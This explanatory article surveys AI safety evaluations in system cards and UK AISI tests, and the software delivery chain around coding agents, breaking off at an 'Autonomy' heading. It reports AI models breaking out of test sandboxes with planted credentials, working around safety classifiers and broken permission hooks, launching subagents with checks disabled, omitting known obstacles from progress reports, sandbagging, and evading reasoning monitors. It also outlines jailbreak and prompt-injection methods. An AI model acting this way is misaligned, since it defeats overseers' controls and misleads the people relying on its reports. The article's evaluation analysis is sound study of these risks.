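# What safety evaluations of AI models cover: system cards, government tests and the software around the model

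## The model, the product around it and how both reach the user

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what harm the model could do or how well the protections around it work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, which some developers call a "model card". Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own test suites.

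Most people use a model through a product, which contains other software that someone had to write, package and deliver. That software can fail, or an attacker can tamper with it, even while the model behaves exactly as it did in testing. Finding out how much of that software the evaluations cover requires distinguishing several things that people usually group together as "AI".

### A coding agent and its parts

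A coding agent is a program that reads a developer's files, edits them and runs commands, with a language model deciding each step. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which OpenAI describes as running locally on the user's computer. A developer can install either with a single command from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. Claude Code is the example used here.

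The model is the trained weights, a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. In this case the weights stay on remote servers, while the agent harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, is on the developer's laptop. The harness passes the model its context, executes its tool calls and asks the developer for approvals. If Claude Code deletes a directory, the model wrote the command, but the harness ran it and determined whether anyone had to approve it first. The user interacts with the AI system, which is the model together with its prompts, filters, tools, harness and hosting.

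The same model can therefore be used in systems with quite different risks. In mid-2026, Anthropic listed sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a walled-off part of the machine, as available for Claude Code in WSL 2 (a Linux environment inside Windows) but unsupported on Windows itself. The same bad command could do more damage on Windows itself than in WSL 2.

Software engineers have argued for some time that testing an AI model is not enough to test the system built around it. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Testing the object-recognition model used for parking does not show that the car is safe, because the car also has to steer and avoid obstacles. The paper leaves interfaces and other non-AI parts to ordinary unit tests. It calls the integration of AI and non-AI parts critical but treats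 it as out of scope. That omission matters for coding agents, because nearly everything an agent does to a machine depends on how the model connects to the software around it.

### From source code to a running agent

Software delivery is the path from source code to the user's machine. The software supply chain is wider and includes all the outside code, tools, accounts and services that a piece of software depends on. Much of the vocabulary comes from an industry specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA.

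The path begins with source, which SLSA's *Terminology* defines as what people directly wrote or reviewed. The developer then adds dependencies, which are ready-made packages from other authors and usually have dependencies of their own. Few teams read all of that code. In the event-stream attack, one of the cases SLSA lists, the attacker published a malicious version of a harmless-looking dependency they controlled, with no matching change in its public source.

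Source code and dependencies are then combined in the build environment, the machines and automated workflows that compile, test, sign and publish the software. An attacker who gets into this environment can alter the software without changing its source. At SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, intruders put an implant on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build, so even a full review of the source would have missed it.

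For each release of Claude Code, Anthropic publishes a manifest signed with its own key. The manifest lists a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for the program on each platform. A user who checks the signature and then the checksum knows that the file is the one the key-holder approved. The macOS and Windows programs also carry their own signatures, but the Linux ones do not. Two other records can describe a package: a provenance attestation is a signed statement of which repository and workflow built it, and a software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of its components. Signatures, attestations and bills of materials do not establish that the code is harmless. If an attacker is already inside the build environment, malicious code can carry a genuine signature and attestation, a gap that mattered in the incidents of spring 2026.

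The registry connects a package's name with a particular file, so its security depends on who can change that connection. One attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that users of Codecov, a code-testing service, downloaded directly. Another uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool, and waited for people to mistype the name. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), from around January 2027 the company, which runs npm, will no longer let access tokens that skip two-factor authentication publish packages directly, and a person will have to approve whatever such a token submits.

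A package can include an install hook, which is code that runs automatically during installation. npm has three stages for these hooks, named preinstall, install and postinstall. Claude Code's npm package pulls in a second package that holds the program for the user's type of machine, and a postinstall step links that program into place. A malicious package can use the same hook to steal passwords before the developer opens anything. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) reported that GitHub called these scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", because one install command ran the scripts of every dependency, including dependencies of dependencies.

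Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs a dependency's install hooks unless the project has allowed them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The project keeps its list of approved packages in a file alongside its code. By default, the new version also refuses dependencies that come straight from a Git repository or a web address. Anthropic now directs npm 12 users to separate installation instructions. Whether hostile code runs during an install therefore depends partly on the machine's version of npm, regardless of the model.

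The program's runtime behaviour is what it does once the developer starts it: the files it reads and writes, the network connections it opens, the permissions it holds, its updates and its outputs. Updates matter particularly because they repeat most of the path to the user without anyone deciding to. By default, Claude Code checks for new versions at startup and periodically afterwards, installs them in the background and uses them the next time it starts. Users can turn this off or follow a "stable" channel that typically runs about a week behind. But Anthropic warns that a newly launched model may need a newer version of Claude Code than the stable channel offers, so a new model can force a change of harness too.

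The remote model is last on the path. After the developer logs in, the program sends its context to a model that Anthropic hosts, or to one available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The signed manifest lets a user check the local program byte for byte, but it doesn't cover anything on the remote servers.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. For example, before GPT-4's release in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The group concluded that it probably could not yet. To test hacking ability, testers often use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack.

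A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. A tester might ask a coding agent to repair a failing program, leave a password for someone else's account in a nearby file, and measure how often the agent uses it without being asked. A particular weakness of these tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such tests can reveal bad behaviour but can never give robust evidence of its absence.

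A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold against someone trying to defeat them. Testers might take a request that the model refuses, such as one for working malware, and reword it or split it into innocent-looking pieces until a version gets through. An agent can also be attacked by someone other than its user. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker makes an agent act for them by placing instructions in material it reads, such as the documentation of a package it is about to install.

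None of the three kinds of result can replace another. A model may be able to write malware, show no tendency to do so unasked, and still write it for a user who words the request cleverly.

### Why a failed test proves little

Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out an ability through better prompts, better tools, more attempts and sometimes further training. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug, in a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model a different harness, or scaffold, and the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

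The logic fits in one line. Let *s(h)* be a model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks under elicitation method *h*, and let its capability *C* be the highest value that *s(h)* takes over all possible methods. Testers can only try some methods, so

best score found ≤ *C*.

A success therefore shows the least a model can do, while a failure shows only that the methods tried so far did not work, and the model may still be capable of the task. Even a success is evidence only about the kind of task tested. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score may not predict how well it would carry out real attacks, which differ from the questions in the set.

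Testers' failure to draw out an ability still provides some information. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing abilities out. If testers fail even with a version that has had no safety training and that they can fine-tune, they have learned something about what a less well-equipped criminal could achieve. That inference no longer holds once somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. It is also weaker for harm that a model causes on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester found or might deliberately underperform in the test, which researchers call sandbagging.

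The Naptime case has a second lesson, which may be more important for the scope of evaluations. The weights were the same at 5% and 71%, and only the software around the model changed. Every capability score for an agent is therefore a score for a model in a particular harness, and it matters a good deal whether that harness resembles the one customers install.

### Where the cards came from

The documents that report these results began as model cards, records of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach one. The proposal responded to failures such as face-recognition systems that worked badly on darker-skinned women, which were discovered only after the systems were in use. The card had nine sections, running from the model's details and intended use through its test data and results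 to ethical considerations and caveats, and it broke the results down by group. The paper included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiling faces and one for a model that detects toxic comments. For a smile detector, describing the model comes fairly close to describing the whole product.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, includes a system card. The *GPT-4 System Card* credits the earlier idea of model cards, but often considers the system as a whole, including measures outside the model such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It reports that the launch version of GPT-4 was much safer in most cases than an early version with minimal safety measures, but that its protections remained brittle in some cases.

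The word "system" was there from the start, but it meant the model and the rules around its use. In 2023 people mostly reached GPT-4 through a website or a programming interface, and there was little on their own machines to examine. The meaning of "system card" has not settled since. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 essay from The AI Research Center, notes that one organisation may use it for the architecture of an application and another for a family of models and the decision to release it. Its example is the August 2025 card for GPT-5, which described a product made of several models and a router that picks between them, but focused its evaluations on particular models.

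### Four meanings of "supply chain"

The term "supply chain" is just as ambiguous, since it can refer to four different things. This confusion does more harm, because a developer can truthfully report that it tested for supply-chain attacks without having tested any of its own supply chain.

*Supply-chain capability* is a model's ability to carry out such an attack when told to. A tester might put an agent in a simulated network and instruct it to slip malicious code into a library that the target company uses. The lower-bound argument applies to this test as it does to any other capability evaluation.

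*Supply-chain propensity* is a model's tendency to carry out such an attack when nobody has asked for one. For example, an agent told to get a program working might use a publishing credential within reach to alter someone else's package because that is the quickest fix. A very capable model may have almost no such tendency, while a mediocre one may be quick to try.

*Installation exposure* is the risk an agent faces when it installs software. The agent is the victim, or at least the attacker's way in. If it picks a lookalike name or a poisoned version, the install hook runs and the attacker gets the developer's files. The model's judgement affects which package it picks, but the outcome then depends on npm's settings, the harness and any sandbox, so testing the model alone can measure only part of the risk.

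A *delivery weakness* is a flaw in the AI developer's path from source to user. If an attacker obtains the credentials used to publish a coding agent, every customer whose copy updates automatically may receive the attacker's program, however well the model scored on the tests in its system card. No evaluation of the weights can detect this, because nothing is wrong with them. SLSA would help with some delivery weaknesses, mainly tampering between source and package, but it does not measure code quality or address a producer that ships malicious code on purpose.

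One of these can lead to another. For example, a coding agent used by an AI company's engineers may install a poisoned package on a build machine, turning an installation exposure into a delivery weakness for all of the company's customers.

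## What developers' system cards test

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model with a system card in November 2026. Anthropic's card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

New cards now appear every few weeks, and much of the content carries over from one to the next. Anthropic published a card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and one for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. These describe many of the methods that appear again in the November cards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews new cards in his newsletter, thezvi. His commentaries on the two November cards quote them at length and dispute some of the companies' conclusions.

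Developers use the most serious tests to help make a formal decision about whether a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both set thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability that require those protections. Other tests, such as those on mental health, are not tied to these thresholds and mostly show whether a new model does better or worse than the last one.

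### Which version of the model takes the test

A company can test the same model in several configurations. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A company can also test the model it is about to release without the production filters, or test the full system that customers use, with the filters and system prompt in place.

Testers want as few refusals as possible when they measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a refused task looks like one the model can't do. They need the filters on to find out whether a criminal could get that help from the public product.

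The names Fable and Mythos reflect this split. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions says the two have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted users and has looser filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a filter in Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic serves a response from Opus 4.8 if the subject is cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it is biology. So a developer who asks Fable 5.2 for help with a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system, may get an answer from an older model, which an evaluation of Fable's weights alone would not cover.

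Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", but describes it as having no safeguards when explaining its evaluations. Presumably the testers ran it with the filters off, while vetted customers get a version with some of them on. If so, even those customers do not use quite the same configuration that produced many of the capability scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is clearer about its agentic tests. The company ran them in Claude Code and in computer use, where the model operates a desktop, "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". The results are therefore evidence about the model's own judgement. They probably make the product look worse than it is, but they can't show by how much or whether the production safeguards work.

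Outside testers sometimes get yet another version of the model. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to check whether the released model crosses a capability threshold. It is less reassuring for a test of behaviour, because later training could make a model's behaviour better or worse.

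The table compares the companies' conclusions. Where it gives an older model's name, the entry comes from that model's card.

| Domain | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Below CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare weapons experts | High, but not Critical |
| Cybersecurity | Below Tier 2, the threshold for fully autonomous operations with new attack methods | Critical |
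| AI research | Below the threshold in the card; Anthropic declared it met a day after release | High for Astra, below High for Sol |
| Alignment | Risk rated low | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | About 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust | OpenAI moved the refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance fell |
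| Agents and prompt injection | Opus 5.5: similar to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test | GPT-6 Astra: separate tests of agents' refusals and of prompt injection |
| User wellbeing | Opus 5.5: similar to Opus 5 on child safety and mental health | GPT-6 Astra: mental-health tests with simulated users |

### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between the two thresholds.

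For Mythos 5.2, the company ran an exercise in which people worked with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Graders scored the reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

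Those figures suggest large and growing time savings. But no report in any round so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only loosely relevant. CB-2 is about replacing an expert's judgement, so the feasibility score is more relevant to it than the time saved. The participants' guesses about what they could have done alone are also weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

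Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have changed its conclusion. The complaint seems fair, since a company that doesn't decide in advance what score counts as dangerous can accept each small rise because it accepted the last one.

The teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. The exercise therefore measured the model together with its tools, although it informed a decision about the model alone. The teams might have scored higher with the same weights and better tools.

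OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6.2 is more mixed. The models did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests for the High threshold and slightly better on tests for Critical, the next level up. Outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought Astra was weak overall at coming up with threats. OpenAI kept both models at High. To prepare for a model that reaches Critical, it has begun developing four scenarios for more detailed analysis.

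### Cybersecurity

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures how many of 1,829 published security flaws a model can find. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Published flaws make scoring easy because the testers know the answers. But the model may have read about some of them in training, so the absolute scores deserve more caution than evidence from new bugs.

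Some evidence of that kind exists, though it comes from Anthropic's partners. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results when scanning the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also passed on a report from an unnamed security firm that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 problems (39%) in a benchmark called ExploitGym, and some of the rest have no solution. Its score on another benchmark, ExploitBench, is close to the maximum, so that test can no longer measure much improvement in its successors.

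Anthropic decided that none of this reached its Tier 2 threshold, which requires a model to run cyber operations entirely on its own, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. The company still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing in Fable 5.2.

OpenAI, by contrast, rated both of its own models, Astra and Sol, as Critical. The two companies define their levels differently, so the ratings don't show that GPT-6.2 is better at hacking. Outside results were again inconsistent, according to Mowshowitz. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Under a programme called Daybreak Red, OpenAI plans to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals, but only to a small group that it has separately approved.

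### AI research

Both companies also test whether their models could speed up AI research, because faster research could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. A company's decision in these tests can depend on how it interprets a single uncertain number.

Anthropic's threshold covers models that can fully automate its research or that double the pace of its progress. In the Mythos 5.2 card, the company judged that using the model internally had not doubled that pace. It relies partly on an in-house index that combines many benchmark results into one score and tracks the trend. The new model was enough of an advance that Anthropic now describes a change in the trend's slope, where it previously saw a one-time jump.

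Mowshowitz thinks the numbers do not justify Anthropic's confidence. He cites an estimate that progress is now 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 fits were at or above the threshold of 2. The most likely value is below the threshold, as Anthropic concluded, but a roughly one-in-three chance of reaching it is hard to call a clear pass.

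A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document that a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so the update doesn't contradict the measurement in the card. But the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration, so the card's conclusion no longer held.

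METR's external testing of Opus 5.5 was narrow. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and ran five tasks. In one of them, the model tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own decision. The findings are useful evidence, but METR did not certify the decision.

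METR thought the version behind Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, but called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Some of the evidence came from Anthropic, which told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

OpenAI uses five main tests for what it calls AI self-improvement, which it divides into an initial and a secondary stage:

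- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks it to find the cause.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.
- NanoGPT measures how far the model can cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks the model to improve an existing language model through further training on a fixed budget.
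- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to train a model on competition data and ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

Unlike Sol, Astra met the High threshold. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment around internal training and testing. Mowshowitz singles out the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. He thinks the five tests give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with the experience of staff who use the model every day.

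### Alignment

Alignment tests are mostly propensity evaluations. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 and several earlier models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks had no solution inside it, so a model had to break out or fail. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
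|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This large fall matters for coding agents, which often work on machines where someone has left a password accessible. But 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56 cases, and a popular agent handles far more tasks than that in a day. The test rate can't be converted directly into a rate for real use, because few ordinary tasks require a break-out.

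Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as the company's most comprehensive alignment test, covering thousands of simulated scenarios, and reports that Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model at that point. Anthropic had also widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

Anthropic found different behavior when it monitored real use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the parts of a harness that decide whether an action may go ahead. In very rare cases, it launched subagents, which are agents working under it, with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic counted these in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task.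 A test with a working harness would not have given the model the chance to work around broken hooks.

Anthropic bases this risk decision on a written argument rather than deriving it mechanically from a score. The argument sets out, in numbered claims, why catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely, and each card describes what has changed. For Mythos 5.2, the company thought that stronger covert abilities had weakened some supporting claims but had not overturned the conclusion, so it kept the risk at "low". It had earlier raised the risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that it encourages the company to excuse one small change after another and keep defending an argument that is no longer credible.

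OpenAI found GPT-6.2 similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The exception was honesty about unfinished work. Both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported what they had done. The card covers this behaviour in a section called Blocker Deception. It could be a serious fault for someone who leaves a coding agent to work overnight, because the agent's report may be all they check in the morning.

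To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are a better guide to everyday behaviour than invented dilemmas, although OpenAI's staff may do different work from its customers.

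### Refusals, jailbreaks and user wellbeing

Refusal tests measure how often a model gives an acceptable response to a harmful request, in a single message or a longer conversation. On single messages, Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall score could fail to show these changes, because gains in one area can cancel out losses in another.

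The results also depend on the product's system prompt. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test. A company that builds its own product on the same model with a different system prompt may not get the same result.

Anthropic rates the severity of jailbreaks, which are requests that get past a model's refusals or filters. It had found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. In early testing of Fable 5.2 on its products claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, it reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than for Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks make the model more useful for legitimate work, but the claim that its filters are still as hard for attackers to beat rests on separate robustness tests.

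OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6.2 had become easier to jailbreak and responded by changing where both models refuse high-risk requests, which is how a system card should work. Mowshowitz considers the fix only partial but credits the company for reporting the problem openly.

Tests of user wellbeing work similarly but concern harm to the person typing. Anthropic's cards cover child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 on child safety and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for users under 18, as well as mental-health conversations in which a simulated user pressures the model. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a test called MentalHealthBench. No catastrophic-risk threshold depends on these results, although far more users will encounter these situations than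 will ask for help with weapons.

### Agents and prompt injection

The tests of agents are the closest to the coding products that people install. Anthropic separates two problems. In the first, a malicious user asks Claude Code to do something harmful. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The two results may share a cause, since a model that helps security researchers when the purpose of a request is unclear will also help some criminals.

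The second is prompt injection, which Anthropic tests separately in coding, computer use and web browsing because each gives an attacker different opportunities. On an external benchmark, Mythos 5.1 resisted these attacks better than any earlier Anthropic model. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card, but Anthropic found it more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

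Anthropic ran these tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without its additional production safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run and introduced an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit. Either could stop an attack that succeeds against the model. A tester would have to repeat the same attacks with the protections on and compare the attacks' success rates to find out how often that happens. The comparison would also reveal failures in the protections, such as a command that the classifier mislabels or a folder that the sandbox leaves exposed.

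In a third test, agents plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but they would also have applied to a reassuring score, so the test can't support a decision either way and needs replacing before the next model.

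### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, weakens many of these results, and both companies report more of it in their November models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had already listed it as a limit on what its alignment tests of the earlier model could establish.

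A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model breaks out of its sandbox at a rate *q* when it takes the situation to be real, and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *p* of the scenarios, then

measured rate = (1 − *p*) × *q*.

Mythos 5.2 had a measured rate of 3.1%. If it suspected a test half the time, *q*, its rate when it doesn't suspect a test, would be 6.2%. If it suspected one 90% of the time, *q* would be 31%. Suspicion alone could account for the whole improvement over Mythos 5.1. If the older model never suspected a test and the underlying rate stayed at 21%, the newer model would reach 3.1% by suspecting a test, and behaving well because of it, in about 85% of scenarios.

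Nothing suggests that the true figure is that high, and it is extreme to assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Some models may behave worse in a test because they think nothing real is at stake. But most of the sandbox scenarios can't be solved honestly, which is unusual enough to arouse suspicion, and counting how often a model mentions a test misses any suspicion it doesn't state.

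The same doubt applies to capability tests, where a model might hold back. Mowshowitz suspects that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's flat biology scores, and he sees possible signs of it in the work of SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute. But the results are confusing and could have other explanations, since the outside groups used different tests and a model can easily improve on some biology tasks and not on others. To tell these explanations apart, testers could check whether scores fall most on the tasks where the model shows signs of being aware of the test.

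Developers try to get around the problem by using evidence that is harder for a model to tailor to an audience. Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. This text is becoming less reliable as evidence, because GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. Monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

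### Where the cards reach the product

Some parts of these cards do cover the software around the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from 2025, listed sandboxing and network access as product-level mitigations. With GPT-6 Astra, the company extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use in which the model calls a tool. That monitor runs on OpenAI's side and doesn't appear on the customer's machine, but it is still part of the AI system.

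The GPT-6.2 card also covers internal deployment, OpenAI's own use of the model, which the company controls in much the same way as outside use. Internal use matters because, according to the card's analysis of the risks from AI self-improvement, a model that helps with research could alter evaluation code or results, create unsuitable training data or introduce vulnerabilities into research software. OpenAI notes that such contributions may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but could undermine the safety measures for later models if they get past automated checks and human review.

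This closely resembles a software supply-chain attack, with the developer's own model as the attacker. In that passage, OpenAI is concerned with research and future models, but engineers also use coding agents to write the products they ship. A hidden flaw in an agent harness's code would reach customers with the next update.

Most of the space in the cards still goes to the model. In Anthropic's 5.1 card, the alignment chapter takes up 49 pages, the general capabilities chapter 40 and the agentic safety chapter 13. The contents list has no heading on how Anthropic builds, signs, installs or updates Claude Code. The first nine chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card have no heading on software delivery either. The text under the headings may still mention the subject, but a company that had tested its release process would probably have given the results their own section.

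Anthropic's 5.2 card includes a supply-chain test of the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. The test does not cover the packages that Anthropic itself publishes, though it is the closest one in the card.

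## What the UK AI Security Institute tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, since November 2023. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI work with it voluntarily. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems and covers cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society. The report does not name models or companies, but AISI has named them in its 2026 posts.

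Developers give AISI access to a model through a programming interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. For cyber tests, AISI has usually switched off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It then runs the model in its own harness, which replaces most of the software a customer installs.

As in the Naptime case, the harness affects the score. AISI raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work on prompts and tools. AISI's best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as an unimproved one.

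Unless AISI specifies otherwise, it runs each task 10 times per model and records the share of successes. The model's score is the average across tasks. The standard error, which indicates how far that average might be off, is

SEM = *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. Since *n* counts tasks and not attempts, running a small suite hundreds of times would not make it much more precise. The formula also can't show whether the tasks resemble real work, and AISI warns that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real conditions.

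### Chemistry and biology

The simplest tests are two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts, mostly with PhDs in relevant fields, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports a model's score relative to theirs. The best biology result in the Trends Report was 60% above the experts' score, which works out at about 61% of the available marks.

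AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Language models grade each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. To check the grading, AISI had some protocols tried in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

A separate study measured uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do. Non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group would imply about 54% in the other group. The study is better evidence about misuse than the question sets because it measures what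 people could do with a model's help, but it tested only whether they could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out.

Some tasks require an agent with search and code tools. In one, the agent designs a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering. By late 2025, models could find the right sequences in online databases but still struggled to assemble them in the correct order. In October 2026, AISI reported a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool gives less protection than its owner might expect.

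### Autonomy

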